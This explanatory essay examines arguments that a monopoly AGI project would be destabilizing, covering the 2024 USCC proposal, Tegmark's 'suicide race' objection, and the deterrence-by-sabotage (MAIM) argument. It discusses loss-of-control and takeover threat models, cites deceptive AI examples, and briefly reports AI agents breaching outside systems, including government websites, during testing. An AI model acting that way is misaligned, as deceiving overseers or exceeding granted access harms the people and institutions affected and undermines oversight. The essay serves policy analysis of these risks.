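# Arguments that a monopoly AGI project would be destabilizing

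## The 2024 proposal for an American AGI Manhattan Project, and Max Tegmark's objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Companies in the United States and China compete to build such systems, and some proposals would replace that competition with a monopoly project, meant to be the only one developing the most advanced AI. The project would be national if one state ran it and multinational if several did.

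Critics argue that a monopoly AGI project would be destabilizing, meaning it would make reckless racing, attacks between great powers or war more likely. The physicist Max Tegmark expects rivals to respond by racing and the race to end in loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", expect rivals to sabotage the project before it can succeed. Tegmark made his objection earlier, in response to a proposal that the US Congress received in November 2024.

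### What the commission proposed

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how the economic relationship with China affects American national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations. The first recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort in which the United States built the first atomic bombs.

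The commissioners attached two specific measures to the proposal. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system the government uses to get materials for defence. A supplier has to fill a DX order for chips, for example, before its ordinary orders. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and send it to Congress, but they were voting on the whole document, so we can't infer from the vote how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

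The proposal's definition of AGI is a little odd because it combines two different thresholds. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched an ordinary professional at everything would meet only the first threshold, while the second is well on the way to superintelligence. The difference matters because a system that outthinks the best humans is presumably harder to control than one that only matches them.

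The recommendation does not ban other projects. The commissioners wrote of companies in the plural, and private laboratories outside the programme could continue their work. Strictly speaking, then, they proposed a race rather than a monopoly. The DX rating somewhat favours a monopoly, because whoever holds the rated orders gets scarce hardware first, but readers have to infer that nobody else would get any.

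The commissioners argued that the United States should be first because some technologies reward whoever gets there first, and the country in front will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and profit economically for decades. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first suggested the idea to the others, told Axios in February 2025 that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead.

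The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was thin. In their key findings on emerging technologies, the commissioners put the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips. They described Chinese AI work as aimed at economic growth and military uses such as unmanned systems, and did not mention a Chinese AGI programme. USCC's later working paper *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts AGI with the Chinese term "general AI", which is about goals like manufacturing productivity and industry-specific models. This doesn't rule out a secret programme, but if China isn't racing to build AGI, an American race may well prompt it to start.

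### The suicide race

Tegmark runs an AI safety research group at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. He replied the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), calling an AGI race "a suicide race." He argues that a system better than humans at general problem-solving is also better at AI research, so it can improve and copy itself very fast. Nobody, he says, knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it goals that match ours. A race leaves no time to find out and creates every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. He thinks the likely result is an uncontrollable intelligence that may already be running the country's critical systems, including nuclear and financial ones.

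Tegmark made the fuller argument a month earlier in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a post attacking the idea that a coalition of democracies should beat China to powerful AI. He distinguishes an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, where both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line.

The winner of the race gets a prize only if people learn to control AGI before they can build it. Tegmark thinks AGI will probably come first, and his argument depends only on that order, not on a date. The evidence is that AGI forecasts kept moving closer, while neither of the two approaches he sees to control is near success. One is to constrain a much smarter system from outside, for instance with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified. The other is alignment, which means giving the system goals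 that suit humanity and that survive its own self-improvement. Tegmark complains that most of what companies call alignment trains language models not to *say* bad things, which is different from not *wanting* them. The first AGI will also probably be a hybrid, a language model connected to memory, code and other tools, and research on controlling hybrids had barely begun.

The post also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Tegmark argues that a company that claims to have one but keeps it from competitors is lying, since even the loser of the race would rather see the winner's AGI under control. He seems to overlook that a company could believe in its plan and still hide it, because publishing it would reveal how its systems work.

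A reader who commented on the post made a better objection, that the examples of deceptive AI Tegmark cited were weak evidence. Some came from tests of what a model *could* do, and others from systems whose developers had never tried to prevent deception. That was a fair point in 2024, but the evidence has grown since. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes new disclosures by AI companies that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Incidents like these are evidence against the view that control is easy, though they don't prove that AGI would be uncontrollable.

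Tegmark's objection rests entirely on loss of control and on racing, not on sabotage. A rival does harm by racing, even if it never attacks anyone. A country could therefore cause the disaster without any rival if the risk of losing control is high enough. A monopoly with no competitors would avoid the part of the argument about racing, because it could take its time.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how high the risk of losing control would have to be. Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Each gets 10 if it alone has a controlled AGI and −10 if only its rival does. Both get −100 if either loses control of an AGI, and 0 if both hold back. The risk that the first country to reach AGI loses control of it is *p*.

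A country that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, for an expected value of 10 − 110*p*. That is worse than joint restraint once *p* exceeds 1/11, about 9%. If both countries race, with an even chance of winning, the 10 and the −10 cancel, leaving each with an expected value of −100*p*. A country that holds back while its rival races has an expected value of −10 − 90*p*.

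| Average result for one country | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, rival holds back | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| It holds back, rival races | −14.5 | −28 |

When *p* is 5%, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −5, though both would get 0 if they held back. At 20%, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too (0 against −12). But if the rival races, racing is still the better choice (−20 against −28), because a country that holds back remains exposed to the rival's accident and gives up its own chance of winning. With these numbers, racing remains the best response to a racing rival for any *p* below 100%.

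So Tegmark's conclusion depends on a high *p* and some assurance that the rival will hold back. At *p* = 20%, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do the same.

Tegmark could reasonably object that the example holds *p* fixed even though racing raises it. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer and higher with two, because each skips testing to stay ahead. Once the risk in the two-way race passes 28%, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races. The best choice therefore depends heavily on how much competition damages safety, as well as on how dangerous AGI is in general.

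Changing the numbers can also strengthen the case for racing. The same commenter suggested that the main question is whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If a country thinks a rival's controlled AGI would be as bad as losing control, and so scores it −100 instead of −10, then at *p* = 20% it needs to be about 79% sure that the rival will hold back before holding back makes sense. This may be why people who agree that AGI could kill everyone still disagree about whether to race for it.

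### The reply that control is achievable

Most supporters of racing don't deny that AI could take over. Tegmark concedes that two of them accept the danger and predict that they will keep control. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series "Situational Awareness" argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In the terms of the example, they think *p* is low or that they can make it low. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 25%. If that is right, the range covers both columns of the table, and we can't use these made-up payoffs to decide which side Amodei should be on.

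When Axios raised loss of control with the commissioners, Kuiken answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He granted that the country would have to confront risks along the way, but his answer compares the 10 with the −10 and leaves out the −100. Randall Schriver, the other commissioner in the interview, expected the administration to accept some regulation eventually, and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

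A stronger reply is that a country with a long lead could slow down near the end and use the time to work on control, and that if it ran a single project, it would have no domestic competitors. This has some force, since Tegmark's inference from "race" to "no time" depends on how close the runner-up is. But it fits badly with the commissioners' own case for urgency, because if China may be further along than anyone thinks, nobody can count on a long lead.

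### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. It would include systems for medical research, self-driving cars and customized education. It would also include today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. *The Hopium Wars* proposes going ahead at full speed with any such tool that meets national safety standards. These would be light for low-risk tools and strict for dangerous ones, much like the standards governments already apply to drugs and aircraft.

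AGI would not meet the safety standards for now. Its developers would have to offer quantitative guarantees, like the requirement that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and because AGI is so dangerous, the standards would cover development as well as deployment. This would pause AGI until somebody worked out how to control it, and the potential profits would give companies a reason to do so. Since a tool is defined by whether people can control it, rather than by how capable it is, an AGI that people could reliably control would presumably count as one.

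Tegmark also argues that AGI adds little at present beyond what tool AI can deliver. If he is right, the prize for winning is smaller. If the prize in the worked example falls from 10 to 2, racing alone stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 2%, instead of 9%.

Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs, and then to harmonize them and press other countries to follow. The comparison with drugs seems weakest on the assurance problem, because a country that bans an unsafe medicine protects its own patients whatever its neighbours do, while one that bans uncontrolled AGI is still exposed to any built abroad. If both governments believe *p* is high, self-interest can do much to make the plan work, but each would still want some way to check on the other. Another commenter made a similar objection, arguing that the winning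 move is "agreement" rather than Tegmark's "not to play", and added that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate are not encouraging precedents.

### What became of the proposal

None of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) repeats the commission's headline proposal from the previous year, an AGI project. On AI, the commissioners asked for tighter export controls, including a rule that Chinese customers could rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. They did put one recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, in a classified annex, which may include the AGI proposal.

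By the time of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the project to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), includes no AGI programme. It says the commissioners wanted security assessments before anyone used downloadable Chinese models in sensitive settings, and proof from chip exporters that sales to China would not crowd out American needs.

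The federal government has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump's launch order in November 2025 compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is different. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a scientific platform, and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that agencies had committed over $5 billion to using AI to speed up research across 278 projects. It is also not a monopoly, since Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies behind $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits for its consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that its head, Darío Gil, described its goal a year in as an "Internet of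 Science".

Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

By then part of the industry had moved towards Tegmark's position. Lau and colleagues recount that in September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. All of these steps were voluntary, and the accord between American executives and their president does not bind Chinese laboratories.

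Tegmark's institute maintained its 2024 position. On 28 September 2026, in response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models, its policy director, Mark Brakel, urged pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Tegmark had begun his argument against the Manhattan Project with this same process, in which AI improves AI.

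## Superintelligence Strategy: why rivals would sabotage a bid for AI monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same process, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, AI research is fully automated and AI systems design their successors. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close. Like Tegmark, they think that anyone who runs a recursion at full speed will probably lose control of it.

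Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran the AI data company Scale AI. Tegmark expects a race, but these three expect sabotage because of what a recursion would mean for everyone else.

### The argument step by step

The argument in their March 2025 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. The first state to control a superintelligence might gain a strategic monopoly, meaning power so great that it could dictate to all others, nuclear powers included.
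2. The most plausible fast route there is an intelligence recursion, which may also end in loss of control.
3. If the state loses control, it endangers every country.
4. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
5. The rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to stop the project whatever they think of the chances of controlling it.
6. They can see the project coming, because it needs enormous datacentres and many people.
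7. They can disable it more easily than its owner can defend it.
8. So they will threaten or attack it before it finishes, and a state that understands this should expect its bid to fail.

A country with nuclear weapons can normally answer an attack by destroying the attacker, so it would be hard for any technology to give one country a strategic monopoly. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing the paper, Hendrycks (2025) concedes that getting around nuclear retaliation is "a high bar". He told Frazier that AI might do it by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stops most of the retaliation. Nobody knows whether such "superweapons" are feasible, but a rival that ignored the possibility would be risking its survival.

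Unlike Tegmark's argument, this one doesn't depend on a high risk of losing control. In the worked example above, a country that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −10 − 90*p*, which is a loss at every value of *p*. An official in Beijing who was sure that the Americans could control their AI would still want to stop them. One reader of Hendrycks's post considered this a big advantage of the argument, because governments only have to believe that superintelligence is possible.

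The dilemma leaves out the case where a state controls a superintelligence and treats everyone else well. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that rivals couldn't count on being treated well, and that American promises wouldn't reassure Russia, for instance. That seems right for adversaries. Allies might trust the promises, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would alarm them too, because losing control of it would endanger them as much as anyone.

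All this gives rivals a motive for sabotage but doesn't show that they would act on it, and attacking a nuclear power's most valued project is dangerous. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims and reviews criticisms of each.

### Why a Manhattan Project would be an especially bad case

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the national project it criticises as a compound in the American desert. The government would use emergency powers to send it AI chips, top researchers would move in, and the stated goal would be to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly. This picture is harsher than the USCC recommendation, which named no site and involved several companies.

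A monopoly AGI project could not be kept secret. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. If the project were at a single site, rivals would also know where to strike.

The project's workforce is another weakness. Hendrycks estimates that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies. He worries that Beijing could pressure those with family in China, though he doesn't accuse them of spying. The US government could exclude Chinese nationals and require security clearances for everyone else, but Hendrycks thinks it would then lose much of the talent it needs to win.

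Private AI companies already have most of these problems. They build huge datacentres and employ the same people, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe their security as remarkably lax. A national monopoly adds concentration and a declared purpose. A company's new datacentre might be for chatbots, but rivals can hardly see a project as harmless when it announces that it seeks dominance. The argument therefore also applies to a private company that starts a recursion, though rivals would be less sure what the company was doing.

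*Superintelligence Strategy* says that no current defence can protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, but argues that moving the project underground would fail too. Construction would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer below ground is hard, and expanding the site would be close to impossible if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the project during the long construction, recruit insiders, hack the datacentre once it was running, or threaten something else the country values.

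The delay seems a better objection than the cost. A government might well find several hundred billion dollars if it believed the winner would control the world, but it couldn't easily win the race after starting several years late.

### The outcomes the authors foresee

The authors set out the possible results of an American project in a branching diagram, which reduces to six paths.

| Path | Outcome |
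|---|---|
| China sabotages the project | Escalation |
| No sabotage; the US pulls ahead and loses control | Human extinction |
| No sabotage; the US pulls ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushed |
| No sabotage; the US pulls ahead and keeps control, but gets no superweapon | Escalation |
| No sabotage; China pulls ahead and loses control | Human extinction |
| No sabotage; China pulls ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | US crushed |

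The project might succeed only partly. In this scenario, the United States runs a recursion and keeps control of it, but the recursion stalls before superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation because it now knows that the United States sought a strategic monopoly. The United States has provoked a rival without gaining dominance. Even people who doubt that superintelligence is near should therefore be concerned, since the project could do diplomatic damage even if they are right.

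The diagram has no probabilities, so the number of paths leading to an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. Superintelligence Strategy calls extreme escalation the typical outcome, but that follows only if China would probably either sabotage the project or resent a partial success. The diagram also has no path where the two governments negotiate before anyone attacks, although much of the paper is about how they might.

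### How much risk a race makes acceptable

Governments might start a recursion even if they understood that it could kill everyone. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials who can't bear to lose to a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. The overall risk grows with each government that does so. If two governments each took an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them would lose it would be 19%.

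*Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the original Manhattan Project. Some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and when Robert Oppenheimer asked what risk was acceptable, Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 33,000 times as high. The paper argues that governments should stay near Compton's figure.

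The story behind the figure is doubtful. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces it to an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck, and points out that the physicists' analysis contained no probability from which anyone could have derived it. Hans Bethe, who led the theory team, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe thought ignition was impossible.

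*Superintelligence Strategy* also places the episode after Germany's defeat, but Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the conversation to July 1943, when the Americans feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. If anything, the earlier date helps the paper's argument. Compton, as Buck quoted him, thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is the opposite of "Better dead than Red". But Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, so it is poor evidence that leaders in a race respect such limits.

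The case for applying Compton's limit to AI doesn't depend on the anecdote, and Kent would make the limit much stricter. He calculates that to be consistent with radiation safety policy, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. It is harder to show that a project meets any such limit. The bomb's designers could use well-established physics to rule out ignition. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence recursion, and "Superintelligence Strategy" notes that people can't safely run repeated large-scale tests of its later stages. In practice, then, applying Compton's limit now would mean not starting a recursion.

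### The precedents for preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Burr and Richelson's article *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, on American deliberations about China's nuclear programme, to show that great powers think seriously about stopping a rival's weapon before it exists. According to National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing strikes and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials discussed preventive military action with Taiwan. The documents in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) include a Joint Chiefs of Staff study of options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities.

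The United States never attacked. The Chiefs thought that joint measures with the Soviet Union offered the best chance, but the Soviet ambassador did not want to take part. Robert Johnson, an analyst at the State Department, warned that a strike might miss some of China's capability and that China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American intelligence had expected a plutonium device, but the bomb contained uranium-235.

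So the case supports the claim that great powers consider sabotage and counts somewhat against the claim that they carry it out. One possible reply is that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it kept a much larger arsenal, whereas a strategic monopoly would leave a rival with no such protection. That difference matters, but only to a government that already believes the monopoly is coming.

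Their other example is Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), which shows that Russell's position was milder than its reputation. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international controls, and he expected it to give in. In a private letter of May 1948 he was more pessimistic and doubted that the Russians would yield without war. Russell's conditional threat is closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind than an unconditional attack would be.

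In both cases, though, the country that considered using force had the bomb and its target didn't. A country that sabotaged an American AI monopoly would be attacking a stronger rival that could respond with nuclear weapons. The precedents would fit better if the United States were falling behind. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time opinion piece launching the paper, describes that hypothetical and suggests that Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres.

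### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Under MAIM, rivals act first instead of retaliating as they would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat of sabotage deters even if the victim can't tell who was responsible, since the project is lost anyway. A drawback of acting first is that rivals have to judge how close a project is to success while they can still stop it.

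In the worked example with a 5% risk of losing control, racing alone was worth 4.5 and holding back was worth 0. Suppose the rival disables the project with probability *s*, and a disabled project is worth −5 to its owner because of the wasted money and time. Racing alone is then worth 4.5 − 9.5*s*, which is negative once *s* exceeds about 47%. The threat of sabotage might therefore deter a country from racing even if it isn't worried about losing control.

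*Superintelligence Strategy* also offers sabotage as its answer to the assurance problem in Tegmark's plan. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A country that can disable a secret project has less need to trust that its rival is holding back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims about MAIM that need different evidence. The first is that the standoff already exists. The paper calls it "the default regime", but its executive summary describes countries as "already approaching" it, and the piece in Time describes them as entering it "soon". Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China probably wasn't aware of the idea. A threat deters only people who know about it, so the vulnerability of today's datacentres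 isn't enough to show that the standoff exists. Hendrycks and Khoja are more careful. They describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which countries attack on poor information, and say it takes deliberate work to turn that into stable deterrence.

Superintelligence Strategy also argues that states should preserve the standoff by leaving their own projects open to attack. Its model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, seeing the defences go up, might strike before they were finished. The paper argues that fortified datacentres would cause the same kind of fear, and that even rumours of them could. It recommends formal understandings against building them.

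One reader complained that Superintelligence Strategy kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to make them come true. The criticism has some force. If sabotage is the default, a government might reasonably conclude that it should protect its datacentres, and the paper needs its further argument about missile defence to explain why it shouldn't.

### Keeping the standoff from becoming war

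*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder with five rungs: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes on AI facilities, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks thinks physical strikes would be unnecessary. Agreeing on the ladder in advance is meant to let a government that discovers an attack on a datacentre recognise it as a limited warning rather than the start of a war.

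They propose several other measures to keep any conflict low on the ladder:

- Make each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, and keep discussing what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja offer intelligence recursion as a red line, and consider "AGI" too vague to be one.
- Improve the means of cyberattack, so that nobody has to resort to physical force.
- Build large datacentres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos.
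- Let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights.
- Use AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, without revealing secrets.
- Set up joint off-switches, so that several states can halt a project together.
- Stop AI chips from reaching terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats may not deter.

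Some of these measures could have conflicting effects. Moving datacentres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would make the attack easier to order. Better cyberweapons might replace missiles, or they might tempt a government to strike early because the attack seems to carry few consequences. Inspection has fewer drawbacks, since it directly addresses the danger that a country attacks a harmless project by mistake, but a government running a secretive national project would find it the hardest measure to accept.

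Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will last years rather than decades, delaying superintelligence until states can verify what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might eventually allow a project with shared benefits or more multilateral control.

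## How likely sabotage is, and whether it would deter or escalate

A standoff can delay superintelligence for years only if rivals would attack and the country they attacked would give way. In December 2025, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave rough numerical estimates for both in the IAPS review of the debate. He restates the argument as three premises, assuming that the United States leads and China is the rival.

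1. China expects that a sole American superintelligence would bring down the Communist Party or end China's standing as a great power (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks, and its attacks delay the American project by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25% chance that the standoff would work. This implies about a 75% chance that it would fail.

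| What happens | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China's attacks cause the delay and the US backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China's attacks cause the delay and the US doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

Damaging attacks therefore happen about 42% of the time. That figure is more relevant than the 25% to whether a monopoly project is destabilizing, because even a successful attack is an attack by one nuclear power on another.

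These are one analyst's judgments, and the premises aren't independent. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Multiplying the figures is still valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, but changing one figure then means revising others. The 42% also leaves out attacks that delay the project by less than six months, and attacks China would make if it only wanted to keep up. In the other direction, the premises leave out successful deterrence, where Washington foresees the attacks and never starts the project.

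One reader of the review instead estimated the three probabilities at 90%, 95% and 70%, counting only low-level sabotage such as hacking. Those estimates imply a 60% chance that the United States backs down and a 26% chance that China attacks but the United States doesn't back down. A higher estimate of the chance that rivals will sabotage a project raises both numbers.

### Whether China would expect to lose its power

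Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt the first premise. Delaney points out that a government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive. But the premise is only about what Chinese leaders expect to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the particular weapon matters less than the pace of development, since a state with vastly better AI could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone could counter them.

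China might also follow so closely that nobody gets a monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in 2025 and thought it could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Sebastian Raschka calculated a shorter gap from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He found that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither comparison includes models that companies have not released.

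The gap in hardware is much larger than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI datacentres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests why a lag of only a few months in models might not reassure Beijing. In an intelligence recursion, the number of automated researchers depends on computing power. If the Tennessee site ran 100,000 of them, the Chinese site could run about 7,000 copies of the same model, so China could fall behind even if it stole every American model.

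It's less clear that Chinese leaders see things this way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation, looked at reports of Chinese official thinking. He writes that, according to most of them, Chinese experts don't think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. This summary is secondhand, but it fits the commission's account of China's interest in industrial AI.

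Mazarr agrees with the Chinese experts. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a long series of small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to arrive. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on everyone. Most of this reassurance depends on him being right about the pace.

A second reader of Delaney's review considered 70% far too high, because the decision would fall to older party officials who would find the threat outlandish, and Chinese technology executives could always tell them that China was only slightly behind. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese security analysts to be as alert as American ones. Both could be right, since analysts can be alarmed without persuading the leadership. Delaney forecasts that leaders will pay more attention as AI's effects become obvious, so their present calm is only modest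 evidence against the 70% figure.

### Whether China would attack

Even a frightened government has to decide when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem" in which the United States could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis adds that the red line Hendrycks favours, fully automated AI research, comes so late that rivals might have too little time to notice and respond once a project crossed it.

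Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes.

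Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated, without giving a precise threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The example seems weaker than they suggest, because anyone who attacks a power grid knows that it is a hostile act, while a laboratory that automates one more part of its research is doing ordinary work and may not realise that it is near a line. Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on the claim that early, limited attacks would show where the line is. That may be true, but the laboratory would then learn where the line is by being attacked.

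An attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a datacentre would be riskier still. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear in flight, so Washington might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war.

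Abecassis doubts that China could do enough damage through hacking or unattributed sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables, which is how people usually expect it to begin. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither.

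So the attacks that are safest for China to order are the least likely to delay the project by six months. The reader who gave low-level sabotage a 95% chance gave direct strikes with massive collateral damage only 20%. The second premise holds only if some attack in between is strong enough to set the project back and mild enough for China to risk.

A monopoly project might make sabotage easier by concentrating its targets. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection when the targets belong to many companies in many places, but it is much weaker if a government collects the country's best chips and researchers at one site.

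### Whether the United States would back down

Delaney thinks it would because the American public has little interest in dominating the world and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return, which would make a bargain easier for American leaders to defend at home. But those leaders might be unwilling to look weak, or might think Beijing was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

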